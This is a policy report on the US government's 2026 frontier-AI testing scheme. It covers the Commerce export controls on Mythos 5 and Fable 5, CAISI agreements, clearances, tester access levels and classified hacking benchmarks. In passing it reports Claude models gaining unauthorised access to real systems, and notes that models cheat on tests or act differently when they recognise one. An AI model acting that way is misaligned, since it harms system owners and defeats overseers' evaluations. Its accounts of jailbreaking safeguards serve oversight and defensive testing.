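Parts of NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, and some analysts learned of this on a Friday in June, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official quoted by The Economist's defence editor said that NSA's red teams had authority to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. The agency may have kept access to earlier versions under older arrangements. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control bureau, later told Congress that the letter had gone through no interagency review. The lack of review may explain why Commerce cut off NSA just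 after the president had put the agency in charge of testing.

**How access returned.** Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

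On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

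### Is it a licence in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now in effect licenses AI models, because the government sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets early access and decides when the public can have it. It also argues that the controls on Anthropic act as a threat to every other developer. As evidence, it cites OpenAI, which two weeks later released its GPT-5.6 models only as a limited preview at the government's request.

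The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on 26 June, calling the scheme "de facto involuntary licensing". Its main complaint was that nobody knew how to get a licence. It argued that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. On this view, developers are worse off than under an ordinary licensing law, where they would at least know what to do.

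Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the controls, makes the opposing argument that the order creates no licensing power, so the courts would immediately stop any official who tried to run a permit system under it.

That is right about the order, but it did little to help Anthropic, because Lutnick relied on export law instead. Export law gave him at least an arguable basis, and the order leaves such powers intact. The courts did not act immediately either. Legion LegalTech sued 11 days after the letter, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week after that. A company whose main product is offline will usually negotiate rather than wait for a judge. Still, the legal objections to the letter look strong, and a ruling that remote access is not an export would remove much of the threat.

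The licensing argument also has a gap. A licence is permission that a company must get before it sells something, and Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale without one. Anthropic had not refused testing either, since by its own account the government had helped attack the safeguards before launch. It could not have followed the framework, which was not due until August. The case is therefore weak evidence that the government punishes developers for staying out, and better evidence that cooperating before a release doesn't protect them afterwards.

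The clearest link between export controls and the voluntary scheme came at the July House hearing where Kessler testified. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler, who runs export controls, came close to an open threat in his reply. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

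*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) went further, reporting that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models resembles a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei did not identify the models or his sources. If he is right, the Center for American Progress has largely won the argument.

On the public evidence, a developer can still release a model without permission, but the government can later force the model off the market without giving a reason at the time. For a company with a large business to lose, this isn't very different from needing a licence. The power is weaker than licensing in one respect, because export controls reach only foreigners. A developer that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, so building such a check is a sensible precaution whether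 or not the company takes part.

The two sides of the June dispute were closer on principle than the quarrel suggests. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress for a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

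### Designation without consent

A developer can decline to give the government access, but it may not be able to decline designation. Asking whether a model is covered is voluntary, but the power to decide is in a separate clause of the Federal Register text that doesn't mention the developer's agreement. That clause could be read to let NSA's director designate a model whose developer never applied.

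To do this in practice, NSA would need access to the model. Once a closed model is on sale, NSA can use it as a customer, but it can't run secret test tasks on an unapproved system. Before release, someone would have to give NSA the model. A developer that deals only with CAISI should therefore check whether its agreement lets CAISI share the model or the results with NSA, which belongs to the testing taskforce that CAISI leads.

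The developer might not even find out, because the order leaves the sharing of assessments to officials' discretion.

Designation by itself imposes no duty, and an unwilling developer could go ahead with its launch. But designation would give Commerce a formal finding by the government's own hacking experts that the model is unusually dangerous, which the June letter lacked. A second letter based on such a finding would probably be harder to challenge as arbitrary, though the doubts about whether access is an export would remain.

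### What speaks for and against each option

**No engagement** is the natural choice for developers of open-weight or less advanced models, which the framework reportedly excludes. For a closed model near the frontier, it saves up to 30 days and keeps trade secrets away from an intelligence agency. It may also help a non-American developer avoid objections at home, which the law firm Ropes & Gray says could arise if the developer gave its model to a US signals intelligence agency.

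The main argument against taking part is Kessler's warning. Ropes & Gray adds a slower risk, that once most of the industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become the standard by which others judge the companies that stayed out.

Staying out may cause less delay than taking part. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, fewer than the 30 the government may ask for to review a model before launch, and most developers will never receive a letter like Anthropic's. But a company can plan around a review before launch. Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using, on a Friday evening, and nobody could tell them when it would return. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public that month, so the shutdown came at a bad time to show investors that the government could switch off its best product.

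**An agreement with CAISI alone** gives a developer the civilian testing that OpenAI and others in industry had asked for. A developer that works closely with CAISI is also dealing with the technical advisers of the Commerce Department, which can impose export controls. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable 5, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

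Anthropic had held an agreement with CAISI or its predecessor since 2024, but that did not protect it. CAISI cannot decide whether a model is covered. Kessler's remark was about the pathway in the order, which CAISI testing alone may not satisfy. CAISI has also lost much of the independence that made it attractive.

**Asking only for a designation** seems possible under the order, which lists the three forms of cooperation separately and does not make one a condition of another. It is unknown whether the framework links them. If the government decides that the model falls below the threshold, the developer can release it with some confidence that the government isn't worried about its hacking ability. A developer that is already fairly sure of that result has the most to gain from asking.

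If the answer is yes, the developer is worse off than before it asked. Officials now know it has a model they consider dangerous, and releasing it on the original schedule would look like defiance. The developer also can't easily explain the decision to its own staff or investors, because the threshold is secret. A company that would refuse the later steps in any case probably shouldn't ask.

**Full participation** gives a developer a say in who the trusted partners are, a chance for defenders to fix weaknesses before attackers have the model, and regular contact with officials who might otherwise learn of a problem from a competitor. The drawbacks are the delay, the exposure of intellectual property on terms the developer must negotiate, and possibly losing use of the model for its own work. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets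 the reported limits on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff. A lab that relies on its newest model for research would be most affected by that loss.

The order does not promise that a developer that completes the process will be safe from export controls. A jailbreak found three days after launch would raise the same questions whether or not NSA had had access to the model for a month, though officials who already knew the model and the company might be slower to impose a licence requirement. That seems to be most of the benefit of joining. It is probably worth 30 days for a company about to release a closed model as capable as Mythos 5, but probably not for a developer well behind the frontier.

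### Why the large companies joined

The companies' own explanations are mostly about predictability. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to both the model and its safeguards, for models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic engineers working beside the testers
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and participation in the clearinghouse for software flaws
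- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry

Anthropic argued that government involvement in releases needs "a durable, transparent process" that gives cyber defenders and others certainty about access, and that regulation should eventually apply the same rules to all frontier developers. It said this on the day the controls ended, so it is hard to tell whether it spoke from conviction or relief. However, it had been working with officials on the approach behind the order for weeks before the dispute.

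OpenAI described its limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a "short-term step" towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", in a statement that Mayer Brown quotes. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. Yet OpenAI also wants compulsory evaluation. One of its executives told Politico that no lab should be making such decisions unilaterally, in remarks that Just Security cites.

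Just Security's less flattering explanation is that the leading companies gain from a scheme that runs on discretion and personal access, because they have both. In its view, they borrow the government's authority, help write the rules and help choose which organisations get the best models first.

### Developers who have not seen the rules

Smaller developers must make the same decision with much less information. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, citing Semafor, reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its previews of the framework. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, or what would happen if they did.

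More than 25 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, have asked the White House to publish the framework. They agree on little else in technology policy, but they argue that secrecy entrenches the most powerful labs. A review takes time and money, and a company has to guess how to prepare unless it knows the rules. If it does, it can hire staff who can get clearances, set aside secure computers and add a month to its launch plan.

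Early access could widen the gap between companies. Ropes & Gray expects a tiered market, in which some companies get the most capable models before others. The law firm A&O Shearman has advised companies that want to become trusted partners to approach the agencies early, which is harder for a start-up without a Washington office. Just Security sees this advice as a sign of patronage.

The scheme could also help smaller firms. If most of them fall outside it, they can release models when they like while the leaders wait for officials. Nolan reports that some people think this would help companies trying to catch up. The net effect depends largely on whether customers come to treat a government review as a mark of quality.

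Developers of closed models that are about to reach the frontier, a fairly small group, probably have the strongest complaint. They may soon have a model that the government wants to see, and they would enter the process without knowing the rules or the officials who run it. The largest companies have known both since at least August. Publishing the procedural parts of the framework would fix much of this.

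### The December request on cryptography

A developer that joins should also expect requests that go beyond the order. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. In VandeHei's similar account, the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, and the administration asked them to pause. He could not establish whether all of them paused.

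In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

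NSA has not clarified the matter. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published the same day, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

If the reports are accurate, the request went well beyond the order, which deals with testing models and releasing them in stages, because it concerned what companies may study inside their own laboratories. There may have been good reasons for it, since VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A company that stayed out of the scheme might still have received the request, because it followed from discoveries that the labs had reported themselves, and few responsible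 developers would keep such a discovery from the government. But the companies agreed to secrecy and tighter security while publicly defending the research, which suggests that they still had room to negotiate.

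## Agreeing terms and giving testers access to the model

A developer that decides to take part needs written terms before it shares anything. The framework has not been published, so the closest public guide to those terms is the set of agreements under which CAISI has tested unreleased models since 2024.

### The CAISI agreements

In 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. If the institute had leaked a model, or OpenAI had withheld one, the other side would have had no contract to sue under and could only have stopped cooperating.

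The arrangement still developed considerably through goodwill. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work that began as consultations and grew into daily contact with government testers during critical phases.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't reveal whether the new versions are binding, but it does describe some of what they allow:

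- CAISI tests models before and after release and does research with the developer.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, the testing taskforce that CAISI leads.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Government testing had become routine, but NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release or how long each one lasted, so it is unclear from this count how thorough they were.

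The line about other evaluators may already let NSA staff work with a model that a developer gave only to CAISI, since NSA belongs to TRAINS. The line about classified environments dates from four weeks before the order. A developer could perhaps join the new scheme by adding an annex to its CAISI agreement, but no official has said whether the framework allows this.

Microsoft signed an agreement with the British institute at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* lists tests of its models, assessments of safeguards, and work on national security and large-scale public safety risks. This covers more than the order does.

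It has also become less clear who the other party to a CAISI agreement is. By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials were due to move to the White House. According to the same report, the White House became involved in about April, when Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. If so, it was involved before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed. The staff's newer reporting line to the White House is informal, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so it is unlikely to appear in any contract. A developer's agreement should therefore name the offices that may use its model instead of granting access to "the government".

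A developer with enough bargaining power should also ask for a binding agreement. Federal laboratories have a standard one, the cooperative research and development agreement, under which a company and a laboratory pool staff and equipment. The law governing these agreements forbids the laboratory from disclosing the company's trade secrets and allows it to withhold the results of joint work from public records requests for up to five years.

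### The protections that the order names

The Federal Register text names six kinds of protection for developers without defining them, so their value depends on the agreement.

A good confidentiality clause would list what the government must keep secret, such as the weights, the architecture, details of the safeguards and the planned release date. It would also bind every agency and contractor that receives this information, including those that did not sign the agreement.

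Rivals and journalists can ask federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but trade secrets are fairly safe. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency obtained from a company, and a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy. The court left open whether information supplied without that assurance is confidential, so the agreement should include the assurance. It should also require the agency to warn the developer before any release, so that the developer has time to object in court.

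The Freedom of Information Act protects the government's own findings less than the information developers supply. The exemption for confidential commercial information covers what an agency obtained from a company, but CAISI writes its own report on how well a model hacks. A separate exemption covers classified reports. An unclassified report on an embarrassing weakness is probably the document most likely to become public, unless the developer signed a cooperative research agreement. Congress can also demand records that the Act lets agencies withhold from everyone else.

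The order lists **nondisclosure** separately from confidentiality, perhaps because it is meant to bind the developer too. The developer will want to keep the right to publish its own measurements and to tell its board, its insurers and other governments that testing took place. A publicly traded company must also disclose material risks to its shareholders, and a designation that could delay its main product might be one. Nobody has reported how the framework deals with this.

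On **cybersecurity**, a developer will want a minimum standard for any system that holds the weights, notice within hours of a suspected breach, and the right to cut off access during an investigation. The developer also needs a clause covering damage the model does during a test. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It is unclear whether the developer or the agency would pay for the damage if a model did this during a government test.

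To limit **insider risk**, a developer would naturally ask for a list of named users, logs it can inspect, and a period during which testers may not join a rival laboratory. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who review several companies' models can unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Axios' account of the framework mentions detailed logs but not who would read them.

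The government could also use this clause to make demands of the developer. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting that administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but left the idea out of the June order because industry objected. Officials could still ask for this ban in an individual agreement, which other companies would not see and so could not oppose.

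The **intellectual property** clause should state that testing gives the government no licence to use the model for anything else, and settle who owns tools that the two sides build together. Test transcripts are a less obvious risk, because a long evaluation produces a large record of the model's best hacking work, which a rival could use to train its own model by distillation. The developer will want the government to guard transcripts as closely as the weights. The developer probably can't get them back, because transcripts of secret tasks are classified.

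The clause on **use** is likely to be the hardest to negotiate. A developer will want the government to use the model only for testing, not for live operations or for training other models on its answers, and to delete every copy afterwards. But the NSA wants models for its own work, and the Pentagon has already had a dispute with Anthropic over a demand for any lawful use.

The use clause should also cover software flaws, since a model that is strong at hacking may find some in real products during the tests. The US government already has a process for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. A developer whose policy is to report such flaws will want the same rule for government tests. But it can't report flaws it never sees, so the testers would have to report them.

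### Clearances in practice

The developer will probably need clearances for an executive with authority over the release, a lawyer, a security officer and a few engineers who understand the model and its safeguards. If the model runs on a classified network, the staff who install and repair it there also need clearances.

The company itself may need a facility clearance, without which it can't keep classified documents on its premises. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the application. Investigators examine the company's foreign owners and investors, and its top executive and security officers need personal clearances. A start-up with a foreign chief executive or a large foreign investor could find getting the clearance harder than doing the tests. Alternatively, a few cleared employees can read the material in a government building, which requires less paperwork,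 but they can't take notes home.

These steps can't be completed in 30 days. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that even the government's expedited hiring routes take three to six months, and that clearance timelines are unsuited to bringing in outside experts during a crisis. If a developer waited to apply for clearances until it asked for a designation, it would probably get them after the testing was over.

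The harder problem arises when the engineers who could fix a fault have no clearance. Suppose NSA testers use details of a secret intrusion method to get past a model's safeguards. They can't send the transcript to the engineer who maintains the safeguards, so an official first has to describe the fault without the secret parts, for example by saying that the filter misses requests disguised as a certain kind of log file. The engineer builds a harmless example from that description, adjusts the filter and returns it to the testers, who run the secret attack again and report whether it still works.

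Each round could take days. By contrast, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed, within one business day, two flaws that CAISI had found in one of its products. OpenAI could also describe the flaws publicly.

A description with the secret details removed may also lead to a worse fix. When government testers built a jailbreak that worked against a wide range of Anthropic's safeguards, the company redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one jailbreak. Engineers who know only the symptom would struggle to see that a redesign was necessary. An engineer with security clearance could make the fix, but the new code and its test cases would still have to reveal nothing secret to uncleared colleagues.

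Work on nuclear weapons, where the secrecy rules are at least as strict, offers an encouraging precedent. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, jointly built a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier already runs on Claude's ordinary traffic, so whatever the agency contributed must have been safe to use outside classified systems. However, the two sides built it without the time pressure of a launch, and doing the same in the last two weeks before a release would be harder.

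Many test results will not require the developer to fix anything. If testers find only that a model is good at hacking, the developer has to decide whom to release it to, and one or two executives with security clearance can make that decision. Engineers have to fix any flaws in safeguards, so the more the government tests safeguards as well as capability, the more engineers the developer needs to have cleared.

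### Where the model runs

Axios' sources described only a "high-security environment" for the model. The model could realistically run in three places. The times in this table are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

| Where the model runs | Who sees the prompts | Who could steal the weights | How fast a new version arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Testers, and the developer unless it agrees not to keep logs | The same insiders and hackers as before the tests | Within hours |
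| A government cloud | Testers, and possibly the cloud provider's staff | The same people, plus administrators of the cloud | Probably days |
| An isolated classified network | Only cleared people with a need to know | The same people, plus anyone cleared to handle the machines | Probably weeks |

**The developer's own service** is the simplest option. Testers send prompts to the developer's servers over a private connection and receive answers, while the weights stay there. If testers find a fault, they might have a corrected version the same day.

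Testing a model on the developer's own servers has two drawbacks for the government. Testers can't send classified tasks to an unapproved system, and even unclassified tasks could end up in the company's logs and later in its training data. Testers also have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the developer will sell. The developer can ease this worry by giving them a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But somebody outside the company needs access to the file to check the fingerprint independently.

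**A government cloud** is a set of data centres that a commercial provider keeps separate from those used by its ordinary customers. Some are approved for sensitive but unclassified work. Others handle Secret or Top Secret material and have no connection to the internet, much like the government's own isolated networks. The provider may be a competitor of the developer, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own models. If the cloud's chips differ from those the model normally runs on, engineers must adapt the software first.

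**An isolated classified network** gives the government the most freedom and the developer the least control. Outside hackers struggle to reach it, but an insider might need only a portable drive to steal the model, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte. The developer can't watch how testers use the copy or switch it off. Updates have to arrive on physical media and pass security checks, so testers might see only one or two new versions in 30 days.

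Computing power could be a further limit. Ten attempts at a single cyber range, at the 100 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI has used, would take a billion tokens. A classified network with few AI chips might force testers to set a lower cap, which would make the model look weaker than it is. The government seems to know about the shortage, since the June memorandum on national security AI, according to Horizon, calls for a "compute roadmap" to ensure that the agencies have enough computing power.

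*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes another way to provide secure premises: having federally funded research centres assess the models. Candidates such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The proposal would add a step to the process and give another organisation access to the model.

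A split arrangement looks most practical. Testers could do all unclassified work on the developer's service, where new versions arrive quickly, and copy the weights to an isolated network only for secret tasks. The developer would then lend one near-final snapshot for a short time. This works only if officials don't classify tasks unnecessarily.

### How far into the model testers can see

Testers given the same model and tasks can reach different conclusions depending on how much of the model they can see or change. The developer controls that access as long as the model runs on the developer's own service. Once the government holds the weights, only the contract limits what it does with them.

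Secure enclaves, hardware that runs a program without letting its operator look inside, could in principle restore some control. But according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, which rules them out on a network with no outside connection.

**Ordinary use** means testing the model that customers get. It is the right way to find out whether the safeguards hold, but a poor way to measure capability, because a refusal looks much like a failure and request limits can leave testers with too few attempts for reliable statistics.

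**Removing the safeguards** solves much of this. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse, and turn off the filters around it. Anthropic gave the two government institutes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each layer of defence in turn.

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so British testers could keep working when a criminal would probably have been banned. It acknowledged that some of the failures they found would have been hard for attackers to reach without such access. A successful attack under these conditions proves that a weakness exists, but is little evidence of how many criminals could exploit it.

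**Visible reasoning** lets testers read the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because the full text would help others copy the model. If a model stops at step 17 of a simulated attack, its reasoning may show whether it lacked a skill or chose not to continue. The reasoning can also show that a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. However, a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that actually produced its answer.

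Developers can also let testers see how the safeguards respond. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and Anthropic gave testers live scores from its classifiers. Testers can use the scores to tell whether a failed attack nearly worked and which change to try next. Both companies report that this access helped testers find weaknesses faster. They have an interest in presenting the partnerships well, but such access could plausibly have sped up the search.

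**Fine-tuning** is extra training on examples that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show in response to ordinary prompts, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. This matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal the weights. If testers fine-tune on classified examples, the model may then reproduce classified information from them. The government would have to treat that copy of the model as classified, and the developer could not inspect it.

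**Internal access** is the deepest level of access. In its lighter forms, testers see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, so they don't have to estimate it from repeated answers. Suppose a model would choose a dangerous command once in 10,000 tries. A tester who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while a tester with the probabilities can read the risk directly.

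Testers with deeper access can watch and alter activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites 2025 work by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues indicating that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses. Much of the research on such methods uses open-weight models, so it is less certain how much the methods would add to tests of the closed models that the order covers.

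Deeper access also makes a model easier to steal. Token probabilities can reveal its size and parts of its architecture, and access to activations may help someone reconstruct some of the weights. For unclassified tests, the developer can reduce this risk by providing deeper access through its own service or by inviting testers to its offices.

For a hacking benchmark, testers could probably get most of what they need from visible reasoning, a generous token budget and a version of the model without safeguards. Fine-tuning is worth adding when the result is close to the threshold. Internal access seems most useful when testers suspect that a model is hiding an ability or are looking for a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model.

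Documents can also save testers a lot of time. Anthropic gave testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests, which let them go straight to the likely weak points. A developer that doesn't want to share its internal test results can at least say whether those results agree with the testers' findings, as OpenAI did for the evaluator METR.

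All of these methods take time. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is about 28 calendar days, nearly all of the order's 30, so the developer and the government would have to agree on access and have the model running before the 30 days begin.

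## How a classified benchmark is built and used to designate a model

Before the 30 days of access can begin, the government has to test the model and decide whether it is covered. NSA has published nothing about how it built its benchmark or what tasks are in it, but anyone who builds a test of hacking ability faces much the same choices. There is also a useful precedent. A US agency used secret knowledge of nuclear weapons to test a company's models, and the company described how the work went.

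### Which tasks need classifying

Some test tasks would give an attacker new information. For example, a realistic task might have the model break into a copy of a popular product through a flaw the vendor hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who read the task would learn about the flaw. That is a good reason to keep the task private, but usually not to classify it, because security researchers routinely keep unpatched flaws confidential and most of the danger passes once customers install the patch. Classification makes more sense if the flaw is in a weapons system, or in power station equipment that operators can't replace for years.

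Other tasks would reveal what the government knows or fears. Suppose NSA has watched a foreign intelligence service use a new way of hiding in a network, and writes a task that imitates it. The task might be of little use to a criminal, but it would show the foreign service that NSA had caught it. NSA has to classify a task like this. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the basic classification rules, requires anyone who paraphrases or summarises classified information to carry the classification over to the new document. A set of individually harmless tasks can also be revealing. If 30 of 50 tasks involved the same kind of industrial controller, a reader could guess what officials were worried about. The rules therefore allow officials to classify a collection for what it reveals as a whole.

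Leaks into training data can spoil any benchmark, but keeping the test private is enough to prevent them, so they are no reason to classify a task. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched AITE, an unclassified programme in which outside organisations supply data that nobody else can see and developers supply models. NIST runs the tests on a closed system and publishes the scores. The programme is still tiny, having started with three tests and results from one model.

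An official could classify the tasks on the grounds that spoiling a test of dangerous hacking ability would itself harm national security. But the official would have to be able to identify or describe the damage, and the rules forbid classification if there is significant doubt about the need for it.

Much of a hacking benchmark could probably stay unclassified. The rules require officials to mark which parts of a document are classified and, where practical, to put a small classified part in a separate annex. If NSA had 40 private but unclassified tasks and 10 classified ones, testers could run the 40 on the developer's own service and discuss the results with engineers who have no clearance. However, the June order describes the whole benchmarking process as classified, and nobody outside knows whether NSA has divided it this way.

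### Building the test

NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own AI evaluations. The public could comment on it until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NSA has not invited public comment on its benchmark, but its staff must have faced most of the same decisions.

Officials first have to choose which ability to test. The order refers to "advanced cyber capabilities" without defining them, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to emerge from the classified process. The right choice depends on whom officials fear. They should measure how far an untrained person gets with the model's help if they fear amateurs, or test whether the model finds flaws that experts miss if they fear foreign intelligence services. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

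Cleared experts then write the tasks. Someone who has broken into real networks knows at which steps intruders usually fail and can build tasks around them. A second expert should try to solve each task to confirm that it can be solved and has no shortcut. Some of these experts may come from outside NSA, since NIST expected the agencies in the TRAINS taskforce to work together on new benchmarks.

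CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, which makes it hard to accept VandeHei's claim that NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. NSA surely has more people who have carried out real intrusions, but probably few of them have much experience testing AI, and few outside specialists in AI testing have the clearance to check their work.

Next, the test's designers fix the conditions, including the tools the model may use, its token budget and the number of attempts. The number of attempts alone can determine the result. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Testers who report average success would give it about 10%, while testers who count any success would probably give it full marks. Counting any success is the better guide if an attacker can retry unnoticed, but the average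 is better if a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

A score also needs a baseline. For a human baseline, professionals attempt the same tasks, and testers record how many they finish and how long they take. This is expensive in a secret test because the professionals need clearances too. A model baseline is cheaper because testers only need to run an older model under the same conditions. It also shows whether the new model gives attackers anything they can't already get. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in June, when it reported that even its small Haiku model could produce the exploit demonstration at the centre of the dispute over Fable 5.

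Setting the threshold is as much a policy judgement as a technical one. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, five of which are complete attacks on well-defended networks. Model A solves 40 tasks but none of those five, while model B solves 30, including two of the five. A threshold of 35 tasks would cover only model A. A threshold of one complete attack would cover only model B, which most people who run networks would worry about more.

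A fixed threshold also goes out of date. UK AISI expected its hardest cyber range to remain difficult for models much longer than it did. If NSA set its threshold in the summer of 2026 at roughly the level of Mythos Preview, most new closed models from the leading developers would probably exceed it by now, and designation would no longer identify unusual models. However, the order directs officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) presumes this wording is meant to reflect a moving frontier.

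Raising the threshold would only mean that officials no longer considered the abilities of models below it exceptional, not that those models had become safer. The order has no procedure for withdrawing a designation, so it is unclear what would happen to models between the old and new thresholds.

Scoring is simple when the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, because it either succeeds or fails. But someone still has to read the transcripts, since models sometimes cheat and some behave differently when they recognise a test. A long evaluation produces a lot of transcript to read, and if the tasks are classified, only people with security clearance can read it.

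### Testing Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge

The best-documented case of government testing with secret material began in April 2024, when Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set out to learn whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic would have struggled to do this alone because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company that wrote good test questions with correct answers could inadvertently create secrets it wasn't allowed to hold.

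Anthropic therefore put a then-frontier version of Claude into a Top Secret environment, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming the company's models. In Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, which excerpts a WIRED story, Marina Favaro of Anthropic's national security policy team says the agency went on to test successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and send feedback. Anthropic's account does not disclose how much Claude knew about weapons.

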